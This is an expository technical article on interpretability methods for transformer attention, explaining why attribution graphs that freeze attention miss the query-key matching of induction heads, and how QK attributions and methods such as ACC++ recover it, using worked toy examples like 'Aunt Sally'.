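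A common way to assign credit is to multiply an input by the gradient with respect to it. For the score at "Sally", this gives $6 \times 0.021 \times 10 \approx 1.3$, but the match accounts for 8.8. A stronger match makes the estimate smaller and less accurate. With a score of 10, the weight is 0.9996 and the match accounts for 9.0, but gradient times score gives only 0.04.

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues suggested induction heads as a test case for gradient-based attribution, because a saturated softmax would give the key a small gradient and hide the role of the preceding token.

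It also affects a widely used shortcut for intervention experiments. In activation patching, researchers copy an activation from a run on one text into a run on another and measure how the output changes. This takes a separate run for every component they test. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each activation's change by the gradient:

$$\hat{c}(n) = \big(n_{\text{patch}} - n_{\text{original}}\big)^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}$$

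Here $n$ is the activation, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the output being explained, such as the logit of "Sally". When "Aunt" becomes "Cousin", the score at "Sally" falls by 6, so the estimated effect on the logit is −1.3 instead of −8.8.

In *AtP*, Kramár and colleagues (2024) compared such estimates with real patching effects and found that the estimates were wrongly low for many important components, especially queries and keys. Their "QK fix" recomputes the softmax with the changed query or key and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. In the Sally example, it would compute the new weight of 0.1 and multiply the change of −0.878 by the copy gain of 10, which gives the right answer. In their tests, the fix greatly reduced the number of important components missed.

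The gradient can also fail when the attention weight starts near zero. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) shows that a small attention weight $\alpha$ becomes large only after its score has risen by about $\log(1/\alpha)$. If the "Cousin" text has 1,000 positions and "Sally" has a weight of 0.001, its score would have to rise by about 6.9. Changing "Cousin" to "Aunt" raises the score by 6, which increases the head's contribution from 0.01 to 2.9. The gradient at the starting point predicts an increase of only 0.06.

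*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) finds instead that most of the error in attribution patching comes from how the rest of the network responds, not from a nonlinearity at the patched component. The two diagnoses are compatible in the Sally circuit, because the softmax is at the patched component when we patch the induction head's key, but downstream when we patch the previous-token head.

The paper adds a second-order correction, which accounts for how the gradient itself changes. On the toy example, this raises the estimate from 1.3 to about 5.0, still well below the true effect of 8.8. With a score of 10, the corrected estimate is only about 0.25, while the true effect is 9.0. A correction computed at one point cannot recover a curve that is flat there and steep further away. These figures are for a single strongly saturated head, though, and the paper reports consistent gains on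 real models with up to 9 billion parameters.

One can recover the 8.8 by following the whole change. This can be done by swapping the words, recomputing the softmax as the QK fix does, or averaging the gradient over all scores between 0 and 6, which is called integrated gradients. All three methods need a comparison text or a baseline, and the answer depends on that choice. The alternative is to explain the score itself, which does not saturate because it comes before the softmax. The score splits into contributions from pairs of query-side and key-side features, and Kamath and colleagues later developed this approach.

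### Methods that freeze attention on purpose

Some attribution methods keep attention constant for a different reason, which is to make the contributions add up to the output. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from an output, such as a logit, and distributes it backwards through the network so that the total stays the same at every layer. Researchers call this conservation.

When gradients flow through the attention score, the attributions no longer sum to the head's contribution. In the Sally example, input times gradient gives "Sally" 9.78 as content. If the gradient also flows through the score, the key side receives 1.3 for the match, and the query side receives the same 1.3 again, because the score is a product of the two. The total is then about 12.3, although the head contributed only 9.78.

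Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, use this kind of propagation in place of the ordinary gradient in attribution patching. Their rule for attention is

$$y_j = \sum_i x_i \, [A_{ij}]_{\text{const}}$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the layer's input and output and the brackets mark a constant. They treat the normalisation denominators the same way. For the activation functions in MLPs, they hold a multiplier constant instead of stopping the gradient altogether, so relevance can pass through an MLP without a transcoder.

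The method was tested on sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives an object to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. Its estimates were compared with the results of real activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts in which the two names had swapped roles. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with the real effects, compared with 0.006 for ordinary attribution patching.

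This large improvement shows that a method with frozen attention can approximate real interventions well. But the method changes several rules at once, so freezing attention may not be the cause of the gain. The comparison also did not test queries and keys separately; it covered the residual stream and the outputs of attention and MLP layers. On the Sally circuit, the frozen-attention rule would do worse than the gradient it replaces. It gives the key no credit, so its estimate for replacing "Aunt" with "Cousin" would be close to 0, while ordinary attribution patching gives 1.3.

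*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) later applied the same rule to attribution graphs. It builds the graphs from individual MLP neurons instead of transcoder features and uses a language model to describe groups of neurons. It computes the edges with the relevance rules of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, treating the softmax as a constant multiplier and stopping gradients through queries and keys. Where the model multiplies two activations element by element, it halves the gradient so that the product is not counted twice. As a result, the contributions at every layer add up to the output logit. Using neurons instead of features does not restore the match on "Aunt", since the edges still carry only content.

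### Two steps, and which one explains the copy

The best argument for freezing is that it gives an exact account of what the head did on the original prompt. The induction head put a weight of 0.978 on "Sally" and added 9.78 to the logit for "Sally", so an edge of 9.78 is correct given that attention pattern. It becomes misleading only when a reader forgets that it depends on the pattern.

Freezing can also be useful because it removes changes in the attention patterns. Elhage and colleagues wanted to know how much their two-layer model depended on content that passes through two heads in a row. They recorded the attention patterns, forced the model to reuse them, and limited how many heads a path could pass through. With the patterns fixed, any change in loss had to come from the content that the heads carried. They found that paths through two heads mattered little.

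Some evidence suggests that fixed attention patterns are often good enough. *Whose Effect Is It?* found that freezing the attention weights preserved 0.90 of the effect of swapping a whole internal state between two runs. It also found that steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, act mostly through the content that attention carries. But for interventions along directions found by training, the effects outside the intended route ran largely through the attention weights.

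*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* gives an example of a graph that works despite frozen attention. Given the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen-3 activates features for "accountant" before it writes "an". When the researchers switched off such features, the model became worse at choosing "an" where it was correct. A graph with frozen attention can show the step of interest here, from the planned noun to its article.

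Elhage and colleagues left the origin of the attention patterns to a second step. For copying, the first step shows only that the head attended to "Sally" and copied it. In the toy example, the head would have contributed 1.0 even if it had spread its attention equally over the ten positions. The other 8.8, about 90% of its contribution, comes from "Aunt" matching "Aunt", which only the second step explains.

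The second step also takes more work than it sounds. The induction head's scores depend on what the previous-token head moved, so explaining them means tracing content through that earlier head's OV circuit with its pattern frozen, and then explaining that pattern too. The process ends quickly in the simple circuit, because the previous-token head attends one position back whatever the words are. In a deep model, an attention pattern may depend on content that several earlier heads moved, each with a pattern that needs its own explanation.

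The number of possible contributions grows as well. Ameisen and colleagues report roughly a hundred active features at each token position, so a single attention score could involve about 10,000 pairs of features, one from the query's position and one from the key's. The relevant matches may also be spread over many heads. These are good practical reasons to begin with the first step.

They do not make the first step an explanation of copying. Elhage and colleagues warned that without key composition one would "totally misunderstand" the previous-token head, which contributes to induction only by influencing where a later head attends. By that standard, a graph that freezes attention can have every edge correct and still omit half of a two-head circuit.

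## What attribution graphs show on copying prompts

Ameisen and colleagues' attribution graph for the Sally prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku contains only the copying half of the induction circuit. Features on the token "Sally" have edges directly to the "Sally" logit and to "say Sally" features, which promote "Sally" as the next word. The graph does not explain how these edges came about.

A direct edge to the logit represents paths that run through attention heads without passing through another MLP layer. The graph also has edges to "say Sally" features, which add to the two-step account by showing that MLPs help to promote the copied name. The two-layer models in which Elhage and colleagues found induction heads have no MLPs, so this route could not have appeared there.

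Attribution graphs explain less than earlier methods did about why the head attends to "Sally", so Ameisen and colleagues write that the case might be seen as "a kind of regression". This is slightly harsh on their own method, because the earlier analysis read the circuit from the weights of very small models, which is much harder to do in a model like Haiku.

A full explanation should answer four questions. The graph shows which token the model copies and by what route, which answers the first. It does not show why the model attended to that position, which is the second. The third is what would happen if "Cousin" replaced the first "Aunt". Here the graph can mislead, because a reader who takes the edges as given would expect no change. The fourth, which earlier occurrence the model copies when there are several, does not arise in a text with only one name. If the text mentioned both Aunt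 Sally and Aunt Ruth, a graph could show how much each name contributed to the output, but not why one contributed more.

### A more informative graph: acronyms

The acronym graph, in which the 18-layer research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", explains much more.

Three features are active on "Digital", responding to the word in different cases and contexts. The researchers treat them as one group because all three promote the same later features and only the word's first letter, "D", matters for this prompt. Such groups lead to features for single letters in their positions, such as "say D_" and "say _A", then to "say DA_", and finally to "say DAG". Features that represent being inside an acronym, or inside one that starts with "N", also support the answer.

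Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by setting groups of features to the negative of their normal activation. Suppressing the features for a word also suppressed the features for its initial, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" affected "say DA_". Suppressing "say _A" at this strength had only a minor effect on the output, partly because the group contains a single feature, but the effect became visible at five times the strength. Because the researchers held the attention patterns fixed, the direct effects of words on initials were almost certain to appear. The effects further along the chain are better evidence that the model combines letters as the graph indicates.

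The graph works better here because the model transforms what it copies. Much of this computation happens in MLP layers after attention has copied the words, and the transcoder features capture it. In the Sally prompt, the name needs no such transformation, so little remains to explain once we take as given which position the model attends to.

Even so, the acronym graph doesn't explain why the model attended to those three words. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this is why "National" has so little influence in the graph. The "N" after the bracket may match "National" and direct attention to the word after "National", much as "Aunt" directs attention to "Sally", but the graph isn't enough to confirm this. If this is what happens, the acronym graph has the same gap as the Sally graph, but the gap is easier to overlook because the rest of the graph is so informative.

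### Why the quality scores give no warning

Ameisen and colleagues rate their graphs with two scores, which *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines as follows:

- Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or input tokens instead of error nodes. Nodes with more influence on the output count for more.
- Replacement is the share of the paths from input to output that run entirely through features. A path that starts at an error node earns no credit.

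To compute them, one first takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges so that each node's inputs add up to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of these rescaled edges, the influence of nodes on one another over paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Consider a made-up, simplified version of the Sally graph:

| Node | Share of its input from each source |
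|---|---|
| "Sally" logit | 60% "say Sally" feature, 30% "Sally" feature, 10% error |
| "say Sally" feature | 80% "Sally" feature, 20% error |
| "Sally" feature | 90% the token "Sally", 10% error |

Two paths run from the token to the logit without touching an error node, so the replacement score is $0.6 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.9 \approx 0.70$. For completeness, the three nodes have weights of 1, 0.6 and 0.78 according to their influence on the output, which gives

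$$\frac{1 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.78 \times 0.9}{1 + 0.6 + 0.78} \approx 0.87$$

Neither calculation depends on why the head attended to "Sally". If a general preference for names had produced the same attention weight, every edge and both scores would be unchanged. The two-layer models without MLPs have nothing for a transcoder to replace, so their graphs would have no error nodes and both scores would be 1, but the graphs would still omit the match on "Aunt".

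Real graphs score lower. Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 for one representative graph from the 18-layer model. With transcoders that write only to their own layer, the scores are 0.78 and 0.37. The scores are useful for comparing ways of replacing the MLPs, as here.

The scores can also show when a graph has been pruned too much. As Lindsey and colleagues explain in their overview of open tools, when pruning removes a feature, its contribution moves to an error node, which lowers the replacement score. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for another acronym from 236 nodes to 27, and its completeness fell from 0.87 to 0.58. But the scores don't reveal the loss of a feature that only helps to direct attention, because that feature has no influence through the graph's own edges. Even before pruning, *Latent Planning Emerges with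 Scale* computes incoming edges only for the 7,500 most influential features, on the grounds that the rest are unlikely to matter. This is reasonable for the paths a graph contains, but it can also exclude features that only help to direct attention.

A high replacement score also doesn't mean that the transcoders reproduce the model's predictions well. In one experiment on GPT-2, Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned transcoders to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The KL divergence between the two sets of predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell slightly too, from 0.723 to 0.705.

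Researchers nevertheless use the scores to validate explanations. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* reports average replacement and completeness scores of 0.53 and 0.83 for its simplified graphs of two prompts about capital cities. It also reports separate tests that swap one place for another, which are better evidence of whether the explanation carries over to a different input.

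*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* computed both scores for 300 conversations of two, four or six turns and found that they rose with length. The researchers have not yet investigated why. A longer conversation also gives a model more positions to attend to. The scores do not measure how the model selects among them, so they can rise while that selection becomes harder to explain.

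### How often the graphs help

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to study a wide range of behaviours in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published examples as success cases. They say that when a graph works, an experienced reader can see its key mechanisms in under ten minutes.

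The estimate is informal and depends on which prompts the researchers chose. It doesn't measure how many of the failures were due to attention, because large error nodes can also make a graph unreadable. In one example, a user disguised a request for malware by scrambling the capital letters, and almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The quality scores can at least detect that kind of failure.

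### Graphs from open models

The open software library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) can build attribution graphs for models that anyone can download, with up to 14 billion parameters. Users can also make graphs without writing code on the website Neuronpedia. According to the overview by Lindsey and colleagues, the library supports Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-4B and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and users had generated over 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by the time it was written.

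Published graphs of repeated text are scarce. The examples in the overview cover two-step factual recall, opposites in French, ambiguous sentences, rhymes and year comparisons, but no copying prompts. Users have made thousands of graphs, and some may well be of copying prompts. Researchers may also see little reason to publish them, since Hanna and colleagues warn that the graphs often miss features relevant to attention. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), which uses the library, also builds its graphs with attention held constant.

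The scarcity is not due to a lack of induction in these models. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) surveyed all 208 attention heads in Gemma-2-2B and found one with an induction score of 0.94. It describes attention to whatever followed a token's earlier occurrence as "a pattern effect, not a value effect". By that description, the graphs leave out the distinctive part of induction.

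One published graph resembles the Sally case. Reasoning models, which write out their steps before answering, often write "Wait" when they are about to reconsider. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses the library's implementation to trace how such a model's computation differs from the computation of the base model it was trained from. When the model predicts "Wait", some of the attribution runs directly from earlier backtracking tokens to the "Wait" logit. The paper describes this as "consistent with base model parameters performing induction".

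That wording is suitably cautious. The edges have the same form as those from "Sally" to its logit, and a head that attends to plausible next words could produce them too. To distinguish such a head from an induction head, we would need to know whether the words before the earlier "Wait" resembled the words before the new one, and whether that resemblance affected attention.

Other kinds of graph recover more of the circuit. *Attention as a Routing Graph* (2026) uses attention heads as nodes instead of features. For "The cat sat. The cat", where the expected next word is "sat", the extracted graph includes known induction-related heads. Across similar prompts, three heads from the known circuit appear almost every time and others only sometimes. Removing the extracted heads did more damage than removing random sets of heads in all 100 induction examples on the smaller of two related models,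 and in 81 of 100 on the larger. A graph of heads can therefore identify much of the circuit, but it does not show what information the query and key shared. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) obtained a clear induction graph in a two-layer model after adding an analysis of which features raise the attention scores.

### Interventions with fixed and recomputed attention

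Changing a feature and observing the result can reveal what an attribution graph omits, but only if the attention patterns are free to change. Researchers can hold the attention patterns fixed or let them change, and they can make the same choice separately for the other features.

For the first choice, Ameisen and colleagues mostly use constrained patching. They calculate the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance, hold them fixed, and recalculate only the later layers. Iterative patching also recalculates the features within the range. This includes more indirect effects, but errors can build up as the features are decoded and re-encoded at each layer. Hanna and colleagues' library uses iterative patching by default and offers constrained patching as an option.

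With either choice, Ameisen and colleagues keep the attention patterns at their original values. Under these conditions, the graphs predict effects fairly well. On 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. This supports the graphs as descriptions of how features affect one another given the attention patterns, but it doesn't measure how much influence the graphs miss by leaving out changes in those patterns.

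In the Sally prompt, suppressing the "Sally" features should reduce support for "Sally" whether attention patterns are frozen or recomputed, because it removes the content that the head copies. Suppressing the record of "Aunt" at the same position should reduce that support only if the patterns are recomputed, because freezing them keeps the head's attention to "Sally" from falling.

A researcher can therefore run the same intervention twice, once with attention patterns fixed and once with them free to change. Any difference between the results must come from changes in attention. The run with fixed patterns can't reveal the missing step on its own, even if the researcher looks only at the final prediction, which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues regard as the most important source of validation.

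However, recomputed runs can be hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues often have to push features to negative multiples of their normal values before the output changes noticeably. An intervention that strong might disturb attention in heads unrelated to the match on "Aunt". Redundant induction heads, like those that Singh and colleagues found in small models, could instead hide a real contribution by compensating for it.

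Replacing "Aunt" with "Cousin" in the text makes such strong interventions unnecessary, because the model recomputes every attention pattern on ordinary English. A sharp fall in support for "Sally" would answer the third question but not identify the heads or features responsible.

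## Explaining the match with query–key attributions

An attention score is a product of two residual stream vectors. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from the current position and one from the position it attends to. Kamath and colleagues use this to explain why a head attended to "Sally". They list the pairs that contributed most to the head's score there and call the result a QK attribution. A second calculation finds which heads carried each edge of the attribution graph, so researchers know which heads' scores to explain.

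### Splitting a score into pairs

The method relies on sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rebuild a vector from a small number of features. An autoencoder trained on the residual stream writes the vector at position $i$ as

$$x_i = \sum_f a_f^{(i)} v_f + b + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $a_f^{(i)}$ is the activation of feature $f$, $v_f$ is its direction, $b$ is a bias that is the same everywhere, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the error, the part that the autoencoder failed to rebuild. Substituting this for both vectors in the score, and writing $W_{QK}$ for $W_Q^\top W_K$, gives

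$$s_{ij} = \sum_f \sum_g a_f^{(i)} a_g^{(j)} \, v_f^\top W_{QK} \, v_g \; + \; \text{(terms that contain } b \text{ or } \varepsilon)$$

Each term in the double sum belongs to one query-side feature and one key-side feature. The other terms involve the bias or the error on at least one side. All the terms together add up exactly to the score. If the model normalises its vectors before attention, the researchers first replace the normalisation with a linear approximation.

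The bias terms can also be informative. If the query-side bias interacts strongly with a key-side feature, the head tends to attend to that feature whatever the current token is. If we ignore normalisation, an interaction between a query-side feature and the key-side bias adds the same amount to every position's score, so it has no effect after the softmax.

Two heads with the same total score can respond very differently to the same edit, and splitting the score into its sources shows why. The toy head has a score of 6 at "Sally" and 0 at nine other positions. In the textbook circuit, the whole score comes from a match on "Aunt", so replacing the first "Aunt" with "Cousin" reduces the score to 0 and the head's contribution from 9.78 to 1.0. If only 4 of the 6 came from that match and 2 came from a general preference for names, the same edit would leave a score of 2, a weight of 0.45 on "Sally",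 and a contribution of 4.5.

### Finding the heads behind an edge

Every head has a score for every pair of positions, so researchers need a way to find which scores matter. Attribution graphs built from transcoders make this difficult, because an edge can span many layers and combine paths through different heads. With 12 heads per layer, a path can pass through any head or stay on the residual stream, which gives 13 options at each layer. Over five layers, there are $13^5$, or about 371,000, combinations before counting the positions in between.

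Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and connecting only features in adjacent layers. An edge then crosses a single attention layer, and the part that runs through attention is a sum over that layer's heads. The contribution of head $h$, which they call its head loading, is

$$L_h = a_s \, a_t \, A^h_{p_t p_s} \, v_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h \, v_s$$

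The source feature has activation $a_s$, direction $v_s$ and position $p_s$, and the target feature has $a_t$, $v_t$ and $p_t$. The attention weight $A^h_{p_t p_s}$ is still the number recorded on the original run, as in a frozen graph, but researchers can now look up the QK attribution for the same head and positions to see what produced the score behind that weight.

The drawback is that edges through MLPs are no longer linear, because an autoencoder on the residual stream only describes the vectors before and after the MLP, whereas a transcoder replaces the MLP itself. The researchers therefore use gradients to estimate the MLP's effect, and they warn that the results may be hard to interpret or may apply only to the prompt being studied. The graph also needs more steps, since a feature that persists across layers has to appear again at each one.

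They tried two alternatives that fully or nearly keep the transcoders' linearity. One adds autoencoders on the output of each attention layer, and the other replaces attention layers with learned multi-token transcoders. In both cases, reconstruction errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions. Their choice seems sensible for a copying prompt, because most of the relevant computation happens in attention.

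### Why the heads attend to "Sally"

Kamath and colleagues traced the inputs to the "Sally" logit and the "say Sally" features at the second "Aunt" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. As in the earlier graph, the inputs came from "Sally" features at the first mention of the name, and a small set of heads carried them. The QK attributions of these heads showed two tendencies, one to attend to names of any kind and one to attend to the names of aunts and uncles.

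The general preference for names would remain even if the text read "Cousin Sally". The preference for aunts' and uncles' names depends on the preceding word, because nothing in the name "Sally" indicates an aunt. The textbook circuit also uses information about the preceding word, but the information here is less specific, because a key-side feature for the names of both aunts and uncles doesn't by itself separate "Aunt Sally" from "Uncle Robert".

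To test this explanation, the researchers selected heads with high loadings between the two positions, roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. They rescaled the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only in the input to those heads' QK circuits. The OV circuits received the original vector, so the name was still available to copy. When the researchers removed the features from the keys, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt instead.

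This experiment isolates the part of induction that freezing attention removes. The result also suggests that the general preference for names was not enough to sustain the copying, since "Sally" was still recognisably a name.

The researchers describe the intervention as removing the feature, but they write in the plot's caption that the model stops copying as they "steer negatively". Pushing a feature below zero can actively direct attention away from "Sally", beyond just removing the feature's contribution to that attention. The test therefore shows that these features can control the copying, but it is less informative about how much of the score they supply at their normal strength.

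The researchers also had to change up to a tenth of all heads, even though a small set carries the edge. They suspect a "hydra effect", in which a later head starts attending to a position when an earlier head stops. They tested this with an experimental control, freezing the attention patterns of all the heads they were not steering. They then needed fewer than half as many heads to produce the same effect. Singh and colleagues found redundant induction heads in small models, which makes such compensation plausible, but Kamath and colleagues leave a closer study of it to future work.

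### How "Aunt" reaches "Sally"

The key at "Sally" can only reflect the word "Aunt" if an earlier head has moved that information there. In the pruned graph, Kamath and colleagues found many edges from the first "Aunt" to "Sally". Most of them connected an "Aunt" feature to a "last token was Aunt" feature, and nearly all the strong edges ran through the same group of heads. So the previous-token information that the textbook circuit predicts is present in a large model.

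The reason these heads attended to "Aunt" differs more from the textbook account because it depends on what the words are. On this prompt, at least, the heads connect a name with its title. The attention scores came mainly from pairs in which the query had a "first name" feature and the key had a feature for titles that precede names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr."

Kamath and colleagues ignored positional information in this analysis, but they expect it to matter. If a text contained several people with titles, "first name" and "title" features would match in every combination, so something else would have to link "Sally" with the right title. The researchers presume that the most recent title should take precedence, but did not test this.

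The Sally prompt cannot separate the two explanations, because "Aunt" is both a title and the previous token. A text such as "my aunt, Sally" would help, since a purely positional head would attend to the comma and a title-matching head to "aunt". The previous-token head in Redwood's two-layer model made a similar exception for "I've". The heads in Haiku could be selective about titles, or ordinary previous-token heads whose positional component the analysis left out. Kamath and colleagues report no steering test for these heads, so the evidence for this half of the circuit is weaker than the evidence for the other half.

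### Two matches at once in "Aunt Mary Sue"

A second prompt shows the textbook match more directly. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary", Haiku predicts "Sue". Two separate interactions contribute to the attention score at "Sue":

- A "Mary" feature in the query interacts with a "token after Mary" feature in the key. This is the literal match of an induction head.
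- A "name of aunt or uncle" feature in the query interacts with the same feature in the key.

The cross terms are weak. For example, "Mary" in the query contributes little when paired with "name of aunt or uncle" in the key. With made-up numbers, the contributions might look like this:

| Query-side feature | Key: "token after Mary" | Key: "name of aunt or uncle" |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 3 | 0 |
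| "Name of aunt or uncle" | 0 | 3 |

A head that blended everything into a single match could reach the same total of 6 with 1.5 in every cell. But when the query contains only "Mary", it would also give 1.5 to an aunt's name that doesn't follow "Mary", while a head with separate matches would give that position 0. The table with separate matches has rank 2 and the blended one has rank 1. Kamath and colleagues conclude that the real table has a rank of at least 2.

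The literal match probably explains why the head attends to "Sue" more than to the first "Mary". Both are part of an aunt's name, so matching on aunts' names alone would do little to favor "Sue", but only "Sue" comes directly after "Mary".

Kamath and colleagues call even this picture "a dramatic oversimplification". They saw several other kinds of interaction, including one between the query-side bias and general name features in the key, so these heads tend to attend to names regardless of the current token. This agrees with Redwood's finding that the simple account of induction is far from adequate even in a two-layer model. In Haiku, the shifted-token match that defines the textbook circuit works alongside matches on meaning and a constant preference for certain tokens.

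### An earlier feature-level circuit in GPT-2

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had already split GPT-2 Small's attention scores into feature pairs in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. They used transcoders for the MLPs and sparse autoencoders for the token embeddings and attention outputs. Their procedure first traces an output through the OV circuits and transcoders with the attention patterns fixed. It then picks out the important attention scores, splits them into feature pairs, and traces those features back in the same way. Researchers can repeat this whenever one attention pattern depends on another.

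The induction example is "Video in WebM support: Your browser doesn't support HTML5 video in WebM." At the second "Web", a feature that promotes single capital letters raises the probability of "M". One "M" feature at the earlier occurrence supplies 35.0% of that feature's activation, and seven related features supply another 33.0%. Most of this contribution passes through one head in the sixth layer.

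That head's attention score comes mainly from "Web" features in the query and features in the key that mark the previous token as "Web". A head in the third layer writes most of these key features, and its attention to the previous token comes from features that collect positional information. Ge and colleagues thus recovered both steps of the textbook circuit, including a positional previous-token head, and found little sign of the additional matches that appeared in Haiku.

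The contrast could reflect the size of the models, but the prompts differ too. "WebM" offers no obvious counterpart to "name of an aunt", so a head that also matched on meaning would have less to match. GPT-2 also adds its positional encoding to the residual stream, where a feature can represent it, so a positional contribution is easier to find in GPT-2 than in models that introduce position elsewhere. Ge and colleagues caution that their analysis covers specific inputs and may not generalise. For the induction example, they report attributions but no interventions.

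### What a list of pairs leaves out

QK attributions explain scores, while the attention pattern also depends on how the scores at different positions compare. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that their method can list the contributions to the score at every position, including negative ones, so the necessary information is available. However, they lack an automatic way to find the comparisons that matter.

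For any two positions, the comparison itself is simple. The softmax gives

$$\log \frac{A_{ij}}{A_{ik}} = s_{ij} - s_{ik}$$

so we can subtract one list from the other term by term. Suppose that the toy text also mentions someone called Ruth, without a title. The general preference for names gives "Ruth" a score of 2, while "Sally" has 6. The weights are about 0.018 and 0.963, and the whole difference of 4 comes from the match on "Aunt". The preference for names adds 2 to both scores and cancels out. A list for "Sally" alone would include that preference among the main contributions, although it doesn't help the head to choose between the two names.

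A long text has far too many such comparisons to inspect by hand. The problem remained in May 2026, when Luger and colleagues wrote that because they examine one pair of tokens at a time, logic that depends on competition among keys "would be invisible to us". Their example is a head that attends to one kind of token if it is present and otherwise to another. The toy head does this, attending to an aunt's name if there is one and to other names otherwise.

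Position causes a second difficulty. Many models use rotary position encodings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. With $R_i$ for the rotation at position $i$, the score becomes

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_Q^\top R_i^\top R_j W_K \, x_j = x_i^\top W_Q^\top R_{j-i} W_K \, x_j$$

With rotary position embeddings, the attention score depends on the distance between the two tokens, but no residual stream feature represents that distance. Kamath and colleagues describe their method for attention without these rotations and say that its basic idea extends to the common variants. The formula supports this, because the score for any pair of positions is still a sum over feature pairs. But the same feature pair can contribute different amounts at different distances. If a text mentioned Aunt Sally twice, the lists for the two mentions could contain identical features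 with different values, and a reader would need the rotation to explain why one mention scored higher. Neither the Sally nor the Mary Sue experiment tests such a case, so it remains open which earlier occurrence the model copies.

The error terms are a more manageable limitation because they at least show how much of a score the known features fail to explain. A large error can still block an explanation. In a multiple-choice example, Kamath and colleagues identified the feature that attracted attention to the correct answer, but error nodes hid much of how that feature arose.

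Finally, an explanation of one prompt may not describe the head in general. Kamath and colleagues label heads by their role on the prompt they are studying and don't expect the label to cover everything a head does. Luger and colleagues give an example from Haiku, which splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens. One head attends from the last three digits to the initial "1". The QK attributions on individual examples suggested a rule for all those years, but when they tried every year in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

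*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) aims for more general descriptions by turning feature interactions into readable rules. In each rule, one feature followed later by another makes some output feature more or less likely. Such rules would be easier to check on new texts than a list made for one prompt.

### Starting from the attention weight

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, address the competition between positions directly. Their method, ACC++, explains the attention weight after the softmax instead of the score before it. It needs one run of the original model and no trained features. For a chosen head and pair of tokens, it works as follows:

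1. It splits the residual stream into the outputs of earlier components, meaning token embeddings, attention heads and MLPs.
2. It splits the head's QK matrix into paired query and key directions, using singular value decomposition. Each combination of a component and a direction is a candidate "signal".
3. It estimates each signal's effect on the attention weight with integrated gradients, which can cope with a saturated softmax.
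4. It removes the signals with the largest estimated effects one by one, recomputing the weight each time, until the weight falls below a threshold.

The key-side calculation includes all the positions that compete for attention. A signal that raises every score equally gets no credit, because it leaves the softmax unchanged. Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) use this property more simply in *Every Component is a Lookup*. They also split scores by component, and they rate each component by how much its contribution varies across positions.

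ACC++ also handles rotary encodings. Franco and colleagues prove that if the query and key matrices have full rank, one can apply the rotations to the residual stream vectors first and then use a single fixed QK matrix for all distances. They confirmed that the query and key matrices are numerically well behaved in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, the last two of which use rotary encodings.

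The procedure gives a different kind of answer from a QK attribution. In the toy head, the match on "Aunt" contributes 4 points and the preference for names contributes 2. With a threshold of 0.5, removing the match lowers the weight from 0.978 to 0.45, so the procedure stops and leaves the preference for names out of the explanation. This keeps the explanation short, but it can omit some matches when several work in parallel. The result also depends on the threshold, which Franco and colleagues set with a rule of thumb.

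ACC++ produces much more readable circuits than an earlier version of the method that approximated attention linearly. In one of the tasks used for the comparison, which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used, one of two people gives the other an object and the model has to name the recipient. For Gemma-2 2B, the average circuit on this task shrank from 688 components and 7,086 connections to 87 components and 215 connections.

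The circuits also show that a head can copy in the same way for different reasons. In GPT-2, one head copies the recipient's name to the output. When the recipient is mentioned second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the copying head matches on that mark. When the recipient is mentioned first, the copying head relies on more general cues about sentence structure.

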